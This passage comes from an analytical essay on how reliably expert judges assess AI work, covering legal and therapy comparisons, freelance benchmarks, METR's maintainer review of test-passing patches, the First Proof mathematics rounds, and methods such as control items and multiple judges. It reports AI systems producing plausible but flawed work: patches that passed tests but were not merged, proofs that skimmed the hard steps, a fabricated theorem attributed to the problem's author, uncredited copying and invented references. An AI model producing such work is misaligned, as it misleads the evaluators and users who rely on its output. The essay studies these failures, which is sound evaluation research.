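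So the professors were not simply choosing longer answers, or answers that scored higher on some combination of the seven features. They may still have responded to style that the features missed. A readability score is based on the length of words and sentences, so it doesn't measure whether an explanation is easy to follow. None of the features captured smooth transitions or the phrasing that lawyers expect from a good lawyer.

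Like style control, the method could also exaggerate the effect of style, especially because it had no separate term for whether AI wrote the answer. So style may explain more or less of the advantage than the predictions suggest.

Salinas and colleagues conclude that the content of the answers probably accounts for at least part of the advantage. That is reasonable, but a judge can prefer an answer's content and be wrong about the law. None of the seven features measured legal correctness, and nobody checked the answers against an independent key, although the professors had labelled 24 of the 40 questions as having a clear answer. The harm flags come closest to a check on correctness, because a judge who flags an answer has usually found something wrong with it, but they miss any mistake the judge overlooks.

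The title of Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* overstates this evidence, since the study measured which answers professors preferred. Julian Nyarko, who led the study, is more careful in the article, saying that how to use AI tools to improve students' learning remains an open question. The 16 professors volunteered from a group of 60 who had recently taught from the casebook. Of the volunteers, 38% worked at top-14 law schools, compared with 22% of the whole group.

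### Psychologists and an advice column

A blind comparison in psychotherapy found a similar preference. Franke Föyen and colleagues asked 43 Swedish clinicians to rate a chatbot's and an expert's replies to an advice column. The clinicians could not tell which were the chatbot's, but they rated those replies higher on emotional empathy and on motivational empathy, or readiness to help, and preferred them overall. Their ratings of scientific quality did not differ significantly.

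The chatbot's clearest advantage was therefore in warmth, which a reader can sense at once. Warmth is part of good psychological advice, and people who feel understood may be more likely to follow it. But scientific quality has more to do with whether the advice is sound, and with only 43 clinicians in the sample, a moderate difference in scientific quality in either direction could easily have gone undetected. The newspaper's experts were also writing for its other readers, so they might have advised a client differently. Nobody followed up with the letter writers to learn which replies helped them.

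### Paid freelance projects

Mazeika and colleagues based the Remote Labor Index on whether a client would accept a piece of commissioned work. They collected 240 projects, mostly past jobs bought from freelancers, each with the brief, the client's files and the finished work. The projects included animations, architectural plans, product designs, games and data analysis. On average, a project had taken professionals 29 hours and cost about $633. AI agents received the same briefs and files.

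Three evaluators independently compared each agent's work with the freelancer's and decided whether "a reasonable client" would accept the agent's work. The majority verdict counted. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards, especially in design. They asked evaluators to spend at most 20 minutes on each project, and evaluators averaged 11. Evaluators were supposed to forgive small flaws or omissions in the AI's version if the freelancer's had similar ones.

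Unlike GDPval and the law professors' study, this test was not blind. The evaluators used the freelancer's work as their reference, so they knew which version came from AI, and their training covered common faults in AI work. The researchers also rechecked every project an agent passed but only a sample of the failures, so rechecking was more likely to lower scores than raise them.

These choices could have mattered for borderline work, but most of the agents' work was not close to passing. Mazeika and colleagues found that 36% of it was incomplete, 18% had corrupted files and 46% was of poor quality, and some work had more than one of these problems. Some agents submitted childlike drawings made of simple shapes, or pictures of a house that changed from one view to the next.

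The best agent, Manus, passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). GPT-5 passed four and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed two. These counts are too small to rank the agents reliably, and Manus's true pass rate could have been anywhere from about 1% to 5%. The six projects Manus passed were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%, so it tended to succeed on the cheaper ones.

### Why GPT-5's two results were so different

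GPT-5 took part in both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Video, 3D models, design, games |
| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Average time to judge | 109 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Judges knew which work was AI's | No, but could guess | Yes |
| GPT-5's result | Won 39% | Accepted on 1.7% |

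One possible explanation is that judges answered different questions. A judge who must choose the better of two reports may pick one that no client would accept, while an evaluator in an acceptance test can reject it. Preference tests could therefore overstate the quality of AI work.

Patwardhan and colleagues collected ratings that make this unlikely to be the main reason. They asked other experts how bad GPT-5's work was in the comparisons it lost to professionals. In about 29% of the ratings, the experts judged the work unfit for use, including about 3% in which they judged it catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis. They most often rated it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so roughly 18% of all its work was unusable, assuming the work that won was usable. An acceptance test on GDPval's tasks might therefore have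 passed about 80% of GPT-5's work.

The Remote Labor Index required AI work to be more than usable. It had to satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's work did. But even if the GDPval judges had rejected every piece of GPT-5's work that lost to a professional's, 39% of its work would have passed, more than 20 times its pass rate on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects.

Most of the difference must therefore come from the work itself. The freelance projects took about four times as long as GDPval's tasks. GPT-5 and the other models in GDPval won most often on tasks that take a professional less than two hours. GDPval's requests also supplied nearly all the context a professional would need. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

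Many freelance projects also required an agent to watch a video, turn a 3D model or play a game to check its work, and the agents of 2025 were poor at this. Their few successes included editing audio, creating logos, writing reports and coding interactive charts. Mazeika and colleagues left out most writing jobs because AI could already do many of them, so the 2.5% underestimates how much of all freelance work the agents could have done. GDPval included much of the office work the models did best, and left out tasks that depend on talking to other people or on specialised company software.

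Agents have improved quickly since then. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. On GDPval's tasks, however, Artificial Analysis rates Opus 5.5 above Fable 5.2, at 1866 to 1830. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means a judge would prefer Opus 5.5's work about 55% of the time. So Opus 5.5 has a slight advantage in comparisons of office work but completes only about half as many freelance projects as Fable 5.2. The two companies may have run the models with different settings, but that is unlikely to explain the whole discrepancy.

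The evaluators' time limit matters more at a pass rate of 41.3% than it did at 2.5%. Evaluators can quickly see that a video is far too short, and the instructions allowed them to stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw. But even an architect may need hours to find out whether a builder could follow an architectural plan. Evaluators are therefore much more likely to pass bad work than to reject good work in 20 minutes. In 2025 there were so few passes that the researchers could correct for this by rechecking them all. At 41.3%, they would have to recheck about 99 projects for a single model, including those whose faults are hardest to find.

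## What happens when expert verdicts are checked against proofs, tests and results

Expert verdicts on programs, proofs and research ideas can often be checked, whereas it is hard to find out whether a law professor was right to prefer one answer to another. Programmers can run tests on code. Mathematicians can go over a proof again once they know the solution, or translate it into a form that a computer can check. Researchers can carry out an idea and see whether it works. These checks also have faults, and experts sometimes find mistakes that a check has missed.

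### Code that had passed its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. For each problem, an AI model writes a *patch*, a set of changes to the project's code, and an automated grader runs tests to see whether the patch works. In March 2026, METR published a report in which it showed such patches to maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts.

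Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, of which 265 had passed the automated tests and 31 had failed. METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch. It paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, and asked them to review as they normally would, except that they should ignore missing tests. As a control, it also included 47 patches that people had written and other reviewers had already accepted into the projects.

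The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches and, judging from the published averages, about 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. With only 47 human patches, the 68% could be off by about 13 points in either direction, but the gap between the two rates is too large to be luck.

METR treats the refusals of human patches as noise, so it divides every acceptance rate by 0.68. This adjustment puts the acceptance rate for AI patches that passed the tests at a little under 60%. METR summarizes the result by saying that roughly half of these patches would not be merged (added to the project), even after allowing for noise.

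This division assumes that maintainers reject some good patches but never accept bad ones. If they accepted 68% of good patches and 20% of bad ones, an overall acceptance rate of 40% would mean that about 42% of the AI patches were good, rather than 59%. But the comparison favours the human patches. Human contributors had usually revised their patches in response to comments, while the AI models had a single attempt, and a maintainer may have recognised a patch from their own project.

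The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to being acceptable. The human patches averaged about 90%, so the maintainers mostly disagreed with earlier reviewers about finishing touches. When METR counted every patch rated above 80%, about 85% of the human patches qualified, and the AI patches still did much worse than their test results suggested.

Some AI patches passed the tests, but the maintainers refused them because they did not fix the reported problem or broke something else in the project. Another programmer could confirm faults like these by running the code. The maintainers refused other patches because the code was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Those patches work, but they make the code harder to change later. The tests rarely rejected valid patches. When maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the tests, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27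 problems.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes an earlier, smaller study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's own researchers, who knew that AI had written the code, then reviewed 15 of the patches and found none ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. One of those four got the main function wrong, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The researchers estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each, whereas the original maintainers had needed 1.3 hours for a typical task.

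Four patches is a very small sample. If maintainers accepted 40% of such patches, they would still reject all four about 13% of the time. The 2025 reviewers also counted missing tests as a fault, which the later study did not, so the two results are compatible.

The percentages are weak evidence about current models, because the newest model in either study dates from 2025 and METR thinks better instructions would remove many of the faults. They are better evidence about judges. Experts who reviewed blind found real faults in code that had passed an objective check, but they also rejected about a third of the work their own projects had accepted.

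### Proofs that looked right for a week

A mathematical proof should be easier to judge than a patch, because it is either valid or not, regardless of style. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians began First Proof, a project to test how well AI systems could prove new results. Their paper of the same name (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) presented ten problems from their own research. They had already solved each problem with a proof of about five pages or less, and they kept the answers encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the problems.

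Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that when the test's organisers tried AI systems themselves, they got a confident proof of every problem, but only two were correct. Several outside submissions looked credible at first, but experts began to question them almost as soon as the answers came out.

OpenAI attempted all ten problems with an unreleased model, and its chief scientist announced that six of the proofs had a high chance of being correct. Within a week, the company decided that one of the six, the proof for Problem 2, was wrong. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that the company's researchers had thought this proof likely correct until they read the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. The researchers were able mathematicians and had asked outside experts for feedback, but they were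 judging their own company's work at the end of what they called a fast sprint.

*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's entry, which used two versions of an AI agent called Aletheia. Each version offered proofs for the same six problems, and a separate AI check approved or repaired all twelve. Human experts then rejected three of them. One proof answered a different question from the one the organisers had asked, one was inadequate, and one contained a serious error.

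The serious error was in Problem 7, a topology question, where the proof used the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the overall form of a shape. If a symmetry pairs off all the points of a shape, folding the shape along that symmetry normally halves this number, so the original number must be even. But this rule requires the shape to be finite in a certain sense, which the proof had not established. The organisers' commentary warned of this fallacy. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) calls the error "highly concealed" and reports that GPT-5.4 had difficulty producing a precise disproof.

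The experts disagreed about only one of Feng and colleagues' preferred answers, the proof for Problem 8. Three outside specialists had passed it before a mathematician at Google expressed doubts. Feng and colleagues then asked for more opinions, and ended with five of seven experts in favour. If five in seven qualified experts would pass a proof, the first three asked would all pass it 36% of the time, so three favourable opinions are fairly weak evidence that a fourth expert would agree.

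None of the seven judges claimed to have found an error. They agreed about what the proof contained, and most thought two of its steps were vague, but they disagreed about whether a proof with those gaps was "publishable after minor revisions", the standard Feng and colleagues had set. Mathematicians never write out every step, so a judge must decide which omissions a competent reader could fill. A weak author can exploit this, since a step the author couldn't prove may look just like one the author left out because it was easy.

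### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

The first round had no funding or formal grading. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organisers found some of the submissions nearly impossible to check. For the second round, in June 2026, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and recruited 30 specialists to judge the results.

In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four AI systems on ten new problems. One system produced no answer to one problem, which left 39 proofs. The referees met at Harvard for two days and received modest research funding for their work. Two or three of them read each proof, which was labelled with a random animal name such as Ocelot or Badger. They knew that AI had written all the proofs, but not which system had written each one.

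The referees could choose among four grades. They were to grade a proof with an error or gap "minor revisions" if they trusted another mathematician to repair it and would not need to see the repair, and "major revisions" otherwise. The organisers told them to give every comprehensible and correct proof at least "minor revisions", however badly it was written. The editors then combined the referees' reports into one decision for each proof.

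| Decision | Meaning | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Only stylistic objections | 5 |
| Minor revisions | Correct, or with errors that are easy to repair | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that needs significant work | 3 |
| Reject | An approach that nobody could clearly salvage | 19 |

Of the 39 proofs, 17 received one of the first two grades, which counted as passes. The best system, ProofCouncil, passed on six problems, and OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro passed on five.

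The editors' summaries mention several disagreements between referees, but none in which one referee would have passed a proof that another would have failed. One referee asked for minor revisions to a proof of Problem 1 that the other found essentially flawless, and the referees of a proof of Problem 8 debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. The pass rate was 44%, at which two referees deciding at random would agree only 51% of the time. This agreement is therefore much stronger than the 94.4% that evaluators reached on freelance projects, where nearly every project failed and evaluators would usually have agreed by chance.

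The First Proof referees also agreed with each other much more often than the NeurIPS committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of papers. But the referees had an easier question, because they only had to decide whether an argument worked, not whether it was important. Some of the proofs were easy to reject, including several that the AI system itself had labelled as partial solutions. The referees were also not entirely independent, since they could ask each other mathematical questions.

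Many of the rejections came with evidence that any mathematician could check, so the case for them does not rest on the referees' agreement alone. For one proof of Problem 3, the referees constructed a counterexample to a central claim. In a proof of Problem 4, a referee noticed that enlarging both shapes by a factor of *c* would multiply one side of an inequality by *c*⁴ and the other by *c*⁵, so the inequality could not hold at every size. A passing grade is harder to confirm, because it means only that two or three people looked for a fatal error and found none.

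The rule about bad writing seems to have worked. One referee called a correct proof of Problem 7 the most poorly written of the four, but it still passed. The referees rejected a generally clear proof of Problem 8 because its most important step was missing.

### Detailed where the proof was easy

According to Abouzaid and colleagues, referees repeatedly complained that the AI systems handled the routine parts of an argument meticulously but passed quickly over the hardest steps. Sometimes the systems asserted that a key claim followed from "standard arguments", or cited a paper that did not contain the result.

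The readable proof of Problem 8 explained easy material at length, then covered the central difficulty in one vague paragraph that cited important but irrelevant books and papers. In another case, all three referees noticed that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had made up a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove. It had attributed this theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the mathematician who set the problem, and then deduced the answer in a few lines.

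A third error, in a proof about random processes, would have been harder to catch. The system identified a property as the key point, then cited a theorem to establish it everywhere. The theorem establishes it only *almost everywhere*, which allows exceptions that together have zero probability, and those exceptions mattered in this proof. The editors remarked that a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error.

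This pattern makes a failed proof look good to a reader in a hurry. Suppose one step in a 40-step proof is wrong. A referee who checks ten steps at random has only a 25% chance of finding the error, and otherwise sees ten correct steps. A specialist who knows which step is hard can check that one first. This is probably the main advantage of expertise in judging proofs, and it disappears if the specialist only skims.

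In these AI proofs, care over routine steps was a poor sign of care over the hard ones. It is usually a reasonable sign in proofs by human authors, though they also write "it is easy to see" about steps that aren't easy.

### Correct but badly explained

By the third round, in October 2026, the balance between substance and presentation had begun to reverse. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) had about 30 referees score correctness, exposition and attribution separately, again without knowing which system wrote each proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that each score ran from −1 to 1 and that a proof counted as correct if it averaged at least 0.5. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released since the second round, solved seven.

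Yet First Proof (2026) reports that a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative scores for exposition, and only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers had adequate citations. A judge who relied on the quality of the writing would have undervalued these proofs and, in the second round, been misled by the readable but failed answer to Problem 8.

The organisers introduced negative scores to discourage systems from submitting answers they had reason to doubt. If a correct proof earns 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0, submitting is worthwhile only when the proof is more likely right than wrong. Siege, a system from Anthropic, declined to answer five problems and solved three of the five it attempted. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none, and every proof it submitted contained major errors.

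### Checking proofs by computer

A computer can check a proof far more strictly than a referee can. Mathematicians or AI systems first rewrite the proof in a formal language such as Lean. Software then checks that every step follows from the ones before, so a phrase like "standard arguments" can't stand in for a missing step.

Such checks have become more important because AI systems now produce proofs faster than people can read them. In early October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 372 families of results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that about half were unverified at release. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, a total of 17 out of 372, or under 5%. Leech and colleagues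 consider such repairs normal in new mathematics, but four days gave readers little time to find more problems.

Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a human reader still has to judge whether that statement means what the mathematician intended and whether the definitions are useful. In *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026), experts reviewed a proof that AI had formalised and Lean had accepted. The paper concludes that AI systems are very capable of completing proofs but still struggle to choose definitions that other mathematicians can build on. A poor definition causes no error in the proof that introduces it, but it causes problems when somebody tries to use it in a later proof.

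### When the reviewer is wrong

As AI systems improve, experts will more often reject correct AI work, an error people usually worry about less than approving incorrect work.

Suppose a physicist grades an AI system's calculation against her own solution, and the two answers differ. If she assumes hers is right but the mistake is hers, she will mark a correct answer wrong. The disagreement at least gives her a reason to recalculate. If she and the system had made the same mistake, their answers would match and she would have no such reason.

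Reviewers can also go wrong for trivial reasons. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines reviews of ten earlier results that OpenAI had published with Lean proofs in August 2026. An early review, partly by Sienicki and Sienicki, had objected to a formula in one of the results. The formula contained the probability that an event fails, written as a symbol with a bar over it. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, changing it to the probability that the event succeeds. The objection was sound for the altered formula, but the proof did not contain that formula, so the reviewers withdrew the objection.

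Two reviewers of another of the ten proofs also disagreed, as the experts had on Aletheia's Problem 8. One recommended minor revisions, while the other recommended major ones because several steps were too compressed to verify from the text. Neither found an error, and the result also has a Lean proof. The stricter reviewer's complaint about the explanation was fair, but the recommendation of major revisions did not mean that the theorem was doubtful.

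### Research ideas after a hundred hours of work

Reviewers can check a research proposal less fully than a finished proof. They can see whether the idea is clear and whether it resembles anything they know, but they can only guess whether it will work.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared proposals from an AI system with proposals from 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. All the proposals followed one template, and an AI model rewrote them in a uniform style so that reviewers could not judge them by the writing. Seventy-nine researchers reviewed them blind and, on a scale from 1 to 10, gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The difference was statistically significant, and many people took it to mean that AI had become better than experts at thinking of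 new research.

The reviewers did not agree much about which proposals were good. Their agreement was 56% on a measure where random scores would give 50%, compared with 66% for reviewers in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. The AI ideas may still have seemed more novel on average, but that doesn't show they were good.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea to carry out, from either a human or an AI. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed blind. After execution, the AI ideas' scores fell significantly further than the human ideas' on every measure, including novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The human ideas ended up scoring higher on many of those measures.

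With only 43 projects, the human ideas' final lead is uncertain, and a good idea can fail because the person who tries it makes poor choices. The larger drop for AI ideas is more convincing, because it compares each idea's scores before and after someone tried it, and the researchers did not choose which ideas to work on. It suggests that the first reviewers had overrated the AI proposals in particular. They were experts who judged blind, and rewriting had removed most differences in style. The content of the ideas apparently misled them, because it seemed more promising on paper than it turned out to be in practice.

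### Copied ideas and invented references

A proposal can also seem novel because the reviewer doesn't know the paper it came from. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for earlier sources of 50 AI-generated research proposals. Unlike ordinary reviewers, these experts were looking for copying from the start. They judged that 24% of the proposals paraphrased an existing paper's method or borrowed heavily from one without credit, and the researchers who wrote the original papers confirmed the cases. With 50 proposals, the true share could be anywhere from about 14% to 37%. Plagiarism detection software missed the copying because the AI had changed the wording.

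The same thing happened in First Proof's second round. Three of the four systems solved Problem 2 by adapting a proof that the mathematician Richard Schwartz had published in 2025. Some of the text followed his paper line by line, down to the labels in his diagrams, and two of the three systems did not cite it. Both referees of one such proof noticed the borrowing at once, but one referee's comments make it clear that he was Schwartz, and few reviewers will know an uncredited source that well. Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that a journal would probably have rejected that proof immediately if a human had submitted it, but it passed under the test's rules because the mathematics was correct.

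Anyone can detect an invented reference by looking it up. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that makes software for detecting AI writing, reported that it had scanned more than 4,800 papers accepted at the 2025 NeurIPS conference and found at least 100 references to nonexistent works, across about 50 papers. Several reviewers had read and approved each of these papers but had plainly not looked up the references. Conference reviewers, who are unpaid and have several papers to read, seldom do. The affected papers were about 1% of those scanned, and a paper with a false reference may still report a sound experiment.

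### Which errors come to light

Judges in these studies made three kinds of mistakes. They passed bad work, rejected good work, or missed faults that nobody could see until someone used the work.

| Error | Example | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Bad work passed | OpenAI's proof for Problem 2 | The organisers published their solution |
| Bad work passed | Invented references at NeurIPS | Software looked for them |
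| Bad work passed | Copied research proposals | Experts searched for the sources |
| Good work rejected | A correct formula in one of OpenAI's proofs | Reviewers looked at the typeset original |
| Good work rejected | Human patches already in use | METR used them as control items |
| Fault visible only in use | AI research ideas | Researchers spent 100 hours on each |
| Fault visible only in use | Unsuitable definitions in Lean | Experts considered how others would build on them |

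The number of examples in each group doesn't show how common the errors are. Users and readers may find faults in work that judges approve, but rejected work usually disappears. Without the 47 human patches, METR could not have known that its maintainers often rejected acceptable code. Judges therefore probably reject more good work than anyone has recorded, and this will matter more as the share of AI work that is good grows.

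The judges who caught the most had better conditions than most reviewers do. The First Proof referees knew the field, had two days, were paid something, worked from written definitions of each grade, and knew that the organisers would publish their reports. METR's maintainers were paid by the hour, with a bonus for careful reviews. Because these advantages came together, the studies can't show which mattered most. Gupta and Pruthi's result suggests that the instructions alone can make a large difference, since an expert looking for a particular fault is much more likely to find it.

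Refereeing under such conditions took 60 days of specialist time, with thirty referees working for two days, or about a day and a half for each of the 39 proofs. By comparison, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had produced its ten proofs for $117 in total. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* quotes Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, describing the grading as "kind of a painful, thankless task". At the same rate, refereeing the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October would take about 1,100 days, or five years of full-time work for one mathematician with expertise in every field.

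## How to design a test that plausible work fails

First Proof's referees spent about a day and a half on each proof, and few organisations could spend that long on every piece of AI work they want to assess. A quicker blind test can catch merely plausible work, but its organisers have to choose carefully what the judges see, which questions they answer and who checks their answers.

### Control items

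Before trusting a panel's verdict on AI work, the organisers should find out whether the panel can tell good work from bad. They can mix in some work that they know to be sound and some fluent work with planted errors, then report how often the judges pass each kind. Those two rates also correct the main result. If judges pass a share *s* of the sound controls and a share *f* of the flawed ones, then:

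share of AI work that is sound = (observed pass rate − f) / (s − f)

If judges pass 90% of the sound controls, 50% of the flawed ones and 70% of the AI's work, then only half of the AI's work is sound. If they pass both kinds of control equally often, this share can't be calculated, because their pass rate carries no information about quality.

Experts often miss planted errors. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 reviewers for the medical journal BMJ a paper with nine major errors in its methods. The reviewers reported 2.58 of them on average, and short training courses barely helped. Some may have stopped listing faults once they had enough to reject the paper, but fewer than 40% of those who did not reject it noticed that the trial had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way.

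Results were somewhat better for financial documents. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in reports, contracts and similar papers, most of them Chinese. In one document, the text gave passenger growth as 10.9% and a table gave it as 5.7%. Human readers found 61% of the errors that took only general knowledge to spot, 45% of those that took financial knowledge and 44% of those that took reasoning across the document.

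Organisers also need error-free controls, because a judge who objects to everything will catch every planted error. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71, but it made 512 comments, and nobody checked how many of its other comments were right. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by including a clean copy of each paper, and found false-positive rates below 10% for most of the AI reviewers they tested.

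Good planted errors are hard to make. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters found that 34% of 50 planted contradictions did not fit the sentences around them, so an attentive reader could have spotted them without understanding the subject. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy that AI systems found almost all of them. He made the set harder by deleting important sentences, and the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, for instance, he deleted the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures. Omissions are a good test of expertise because a reader has to know what should be there to notice that it is missing.

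Controls that are meant to be sound need checking too, since He and colleagues found 187 errors in a sample of 50 real financial documents. Gilbert reports in *First Proof, Second Proof* that mathematicians were due to check the human solutions for First Proof's second round some weeks before the test. METR avoided this work by using patches that projects had already merged. Organisers also have to keep their controls secret, because a developer who has seen them can train a system on them.

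### Questioning the author

Colby and Hilf thought that ideal judges would conduct the interviews themselves. Experiments so far show little benefit from letting judges ask questions, although doing so should make it easier to expose an author who does not understand the work.

In *Judging the Judges* (Rathi, Bergen and Jones, 2025), students chatted for up to five minutes with either a person or an AI system and said which it was. Other students from the same university judged from the transcripts. The questioners were right 64% of the time and the readers 60%, which is not a significant difference. An earlier study, *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), found a much larger gap, 64.8% to 48.6%, but its questioners were recruited through social media while its readers were students, so the newer comparison is fairer. Asking the questions may still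 help modestly, since questioners in the newer study recognised AI systems 60% of the time and readers 53%.

The 2025 experiment included ELIZA, Weizenbaum's chatbot from the 1960s, as a control. The readers recognised it as a machine 88% of the time, so they were paying attention. Yet when GPT-4o was instructed to write informally and make spelling mistakes, they judged it to be human 84% of the time, more often than they did real people. Judges who catch an easy control may still miss a harder case, so planted errors should be about as hard to find as the errors that worry the organisers.

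The students' ratings of their own knowledge of language models did not predict their accuracy, but the frequent AI users in Russell and colleagues' study were nearly perfect at spotting AI articles. Organisers should therefore choose judges by testing them on sample cases, not by asking how much they know. Judging quality requires knowing both the subject and how AI systems usually fail. Few people know both well, but a panel can include experts in each.

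These experiments tested whether people could identify a machine in casual conversation. Asking an analyst why she expects a company's margins to double is different and may work better. The questions should probably follow a fixed structure, as they do in better job interviews. But the speed and style of the answers may reveal which author is a machine. Collins's success with the physicists also shows that someone can answer well without being able to do the work.

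### Several judges

If one judge is right 82% of the time, the accuracy implied by agreement in GDPval, a majority of three will be right more often, provided they make their errors independently. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.82³ + 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 = 0.914

If each judge is right 82% of the time and the judges err independently, a majority of three is right about 91% of the time, and a majority of five about 96%. But suppose that 15% of the memos in a test are wrong in a way that fools every judge. Each judge can still be right 82% of the time overall by doing very well on the rest, but a majority of three is then right only about 85% of the time, and adding judges can't raise that above 85%. The judges will also be unanimous about the memos that fool them.

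Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this matters for AI judges. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, then a panel of *k* judges is worth about this many independent ones:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and even a panel of hundreds would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6. The nine models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, while nine equally accurate independent judges would have reached about 94%. Kohli estimates that groups of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, so human judges share errors too, though fewer of them. Part of the models' shortfall may come from the answer key,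 which was the majority opinion of 100 people about sentences that are often ambiguous.

Litvak's results seem to point the other way because he pooled his AI systems' findings instead of taking a vote, which is a much better method for catching errors. His best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. Suppose each of three judges has a 45% chance of finding a particular error, independently of the others. A majority will find it only about 43% of the time, slightly less often than one judge working alone, but at least one of the three will find it 83% of the time. If someone then checks each reported fault, a single judge who is right can decide the matter, as one First Proof referee did by showing that an inequality could not hold at every size.

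Pooling reports also pools the false alarms, so organisers have to pay to have the reports checked. The judges must work separately at first. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a paper scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This was only one paper, and the scores may be closer just because all four had read the same list of faults.

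### Scoring by parts

Colby and Hilf learned more from the psychiatrists in their study by asking specific questions. Asking a judge separately about the facts, the calculations and the reasoning should likewise make it harder for the judge to approve all three just because the writing is good.

In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three social scientists used a rubric, a written scoring guide, to judge 280 outputs from AI research systems on feasibility, the credibility of the method and consistency. Their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.67, far higher than journal reviewers usually reach. But nobody gave the same outputs to judges without a rubric, so the rubric may not be the reason. The evidence from AI reviewers is more direct. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models found 22.2% of errors when instructed to verify a paper's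 claims, up from 12.1% without those instructions. Detailed instructions also raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate on Zubeldia and colleagues' astrophysics papers from 12% to 37%, but hardly changed GPT-5.5's, which was already about 60%.

A rubric covers only what its designers thought of, which is why Mazeika and colleagues gave up on detailed checklists for the Remote Labor Index. Averaging the scores for each part can also hide a serious fault. A memo that scores 9 out of 10 for clarity, structure, research and risk but 1 for its valuation averages 7.4, although nobody should act on it. The social scientists had a better rule, which failed the whole output if any part had a critical defect. Judges should also have space to report a serious fault that fits none of the headings, and should give their overall verdict only after scoring the parts.

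### Length and format

Organisers can stop judges from rewarding length and polish by setting a word limit and giving every piece the same format, or by having a model rewrite everything in one style, as Si and colleagues did.

Since presentation is often part of the job, these steps can also remove real quality. A model that rewrites a vague argument may also repair a gap or hide it. Organisers can avoid most of these problems by having one group of judges assess the substance in a plain version while another scores the presentation of the original. Someone should compare a sample of the plain versions with the originals to check for gaps that the rewriting repaired or hid.

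Organisers can also measure how much presentation sways their judges by preparing plain and polished versions of some control memos. If judges pass 20% of the flawed memos in plain form and 40% of the same memos in polished form, the organisers know how much less to trust a pass for polished work.

### Waiting for results

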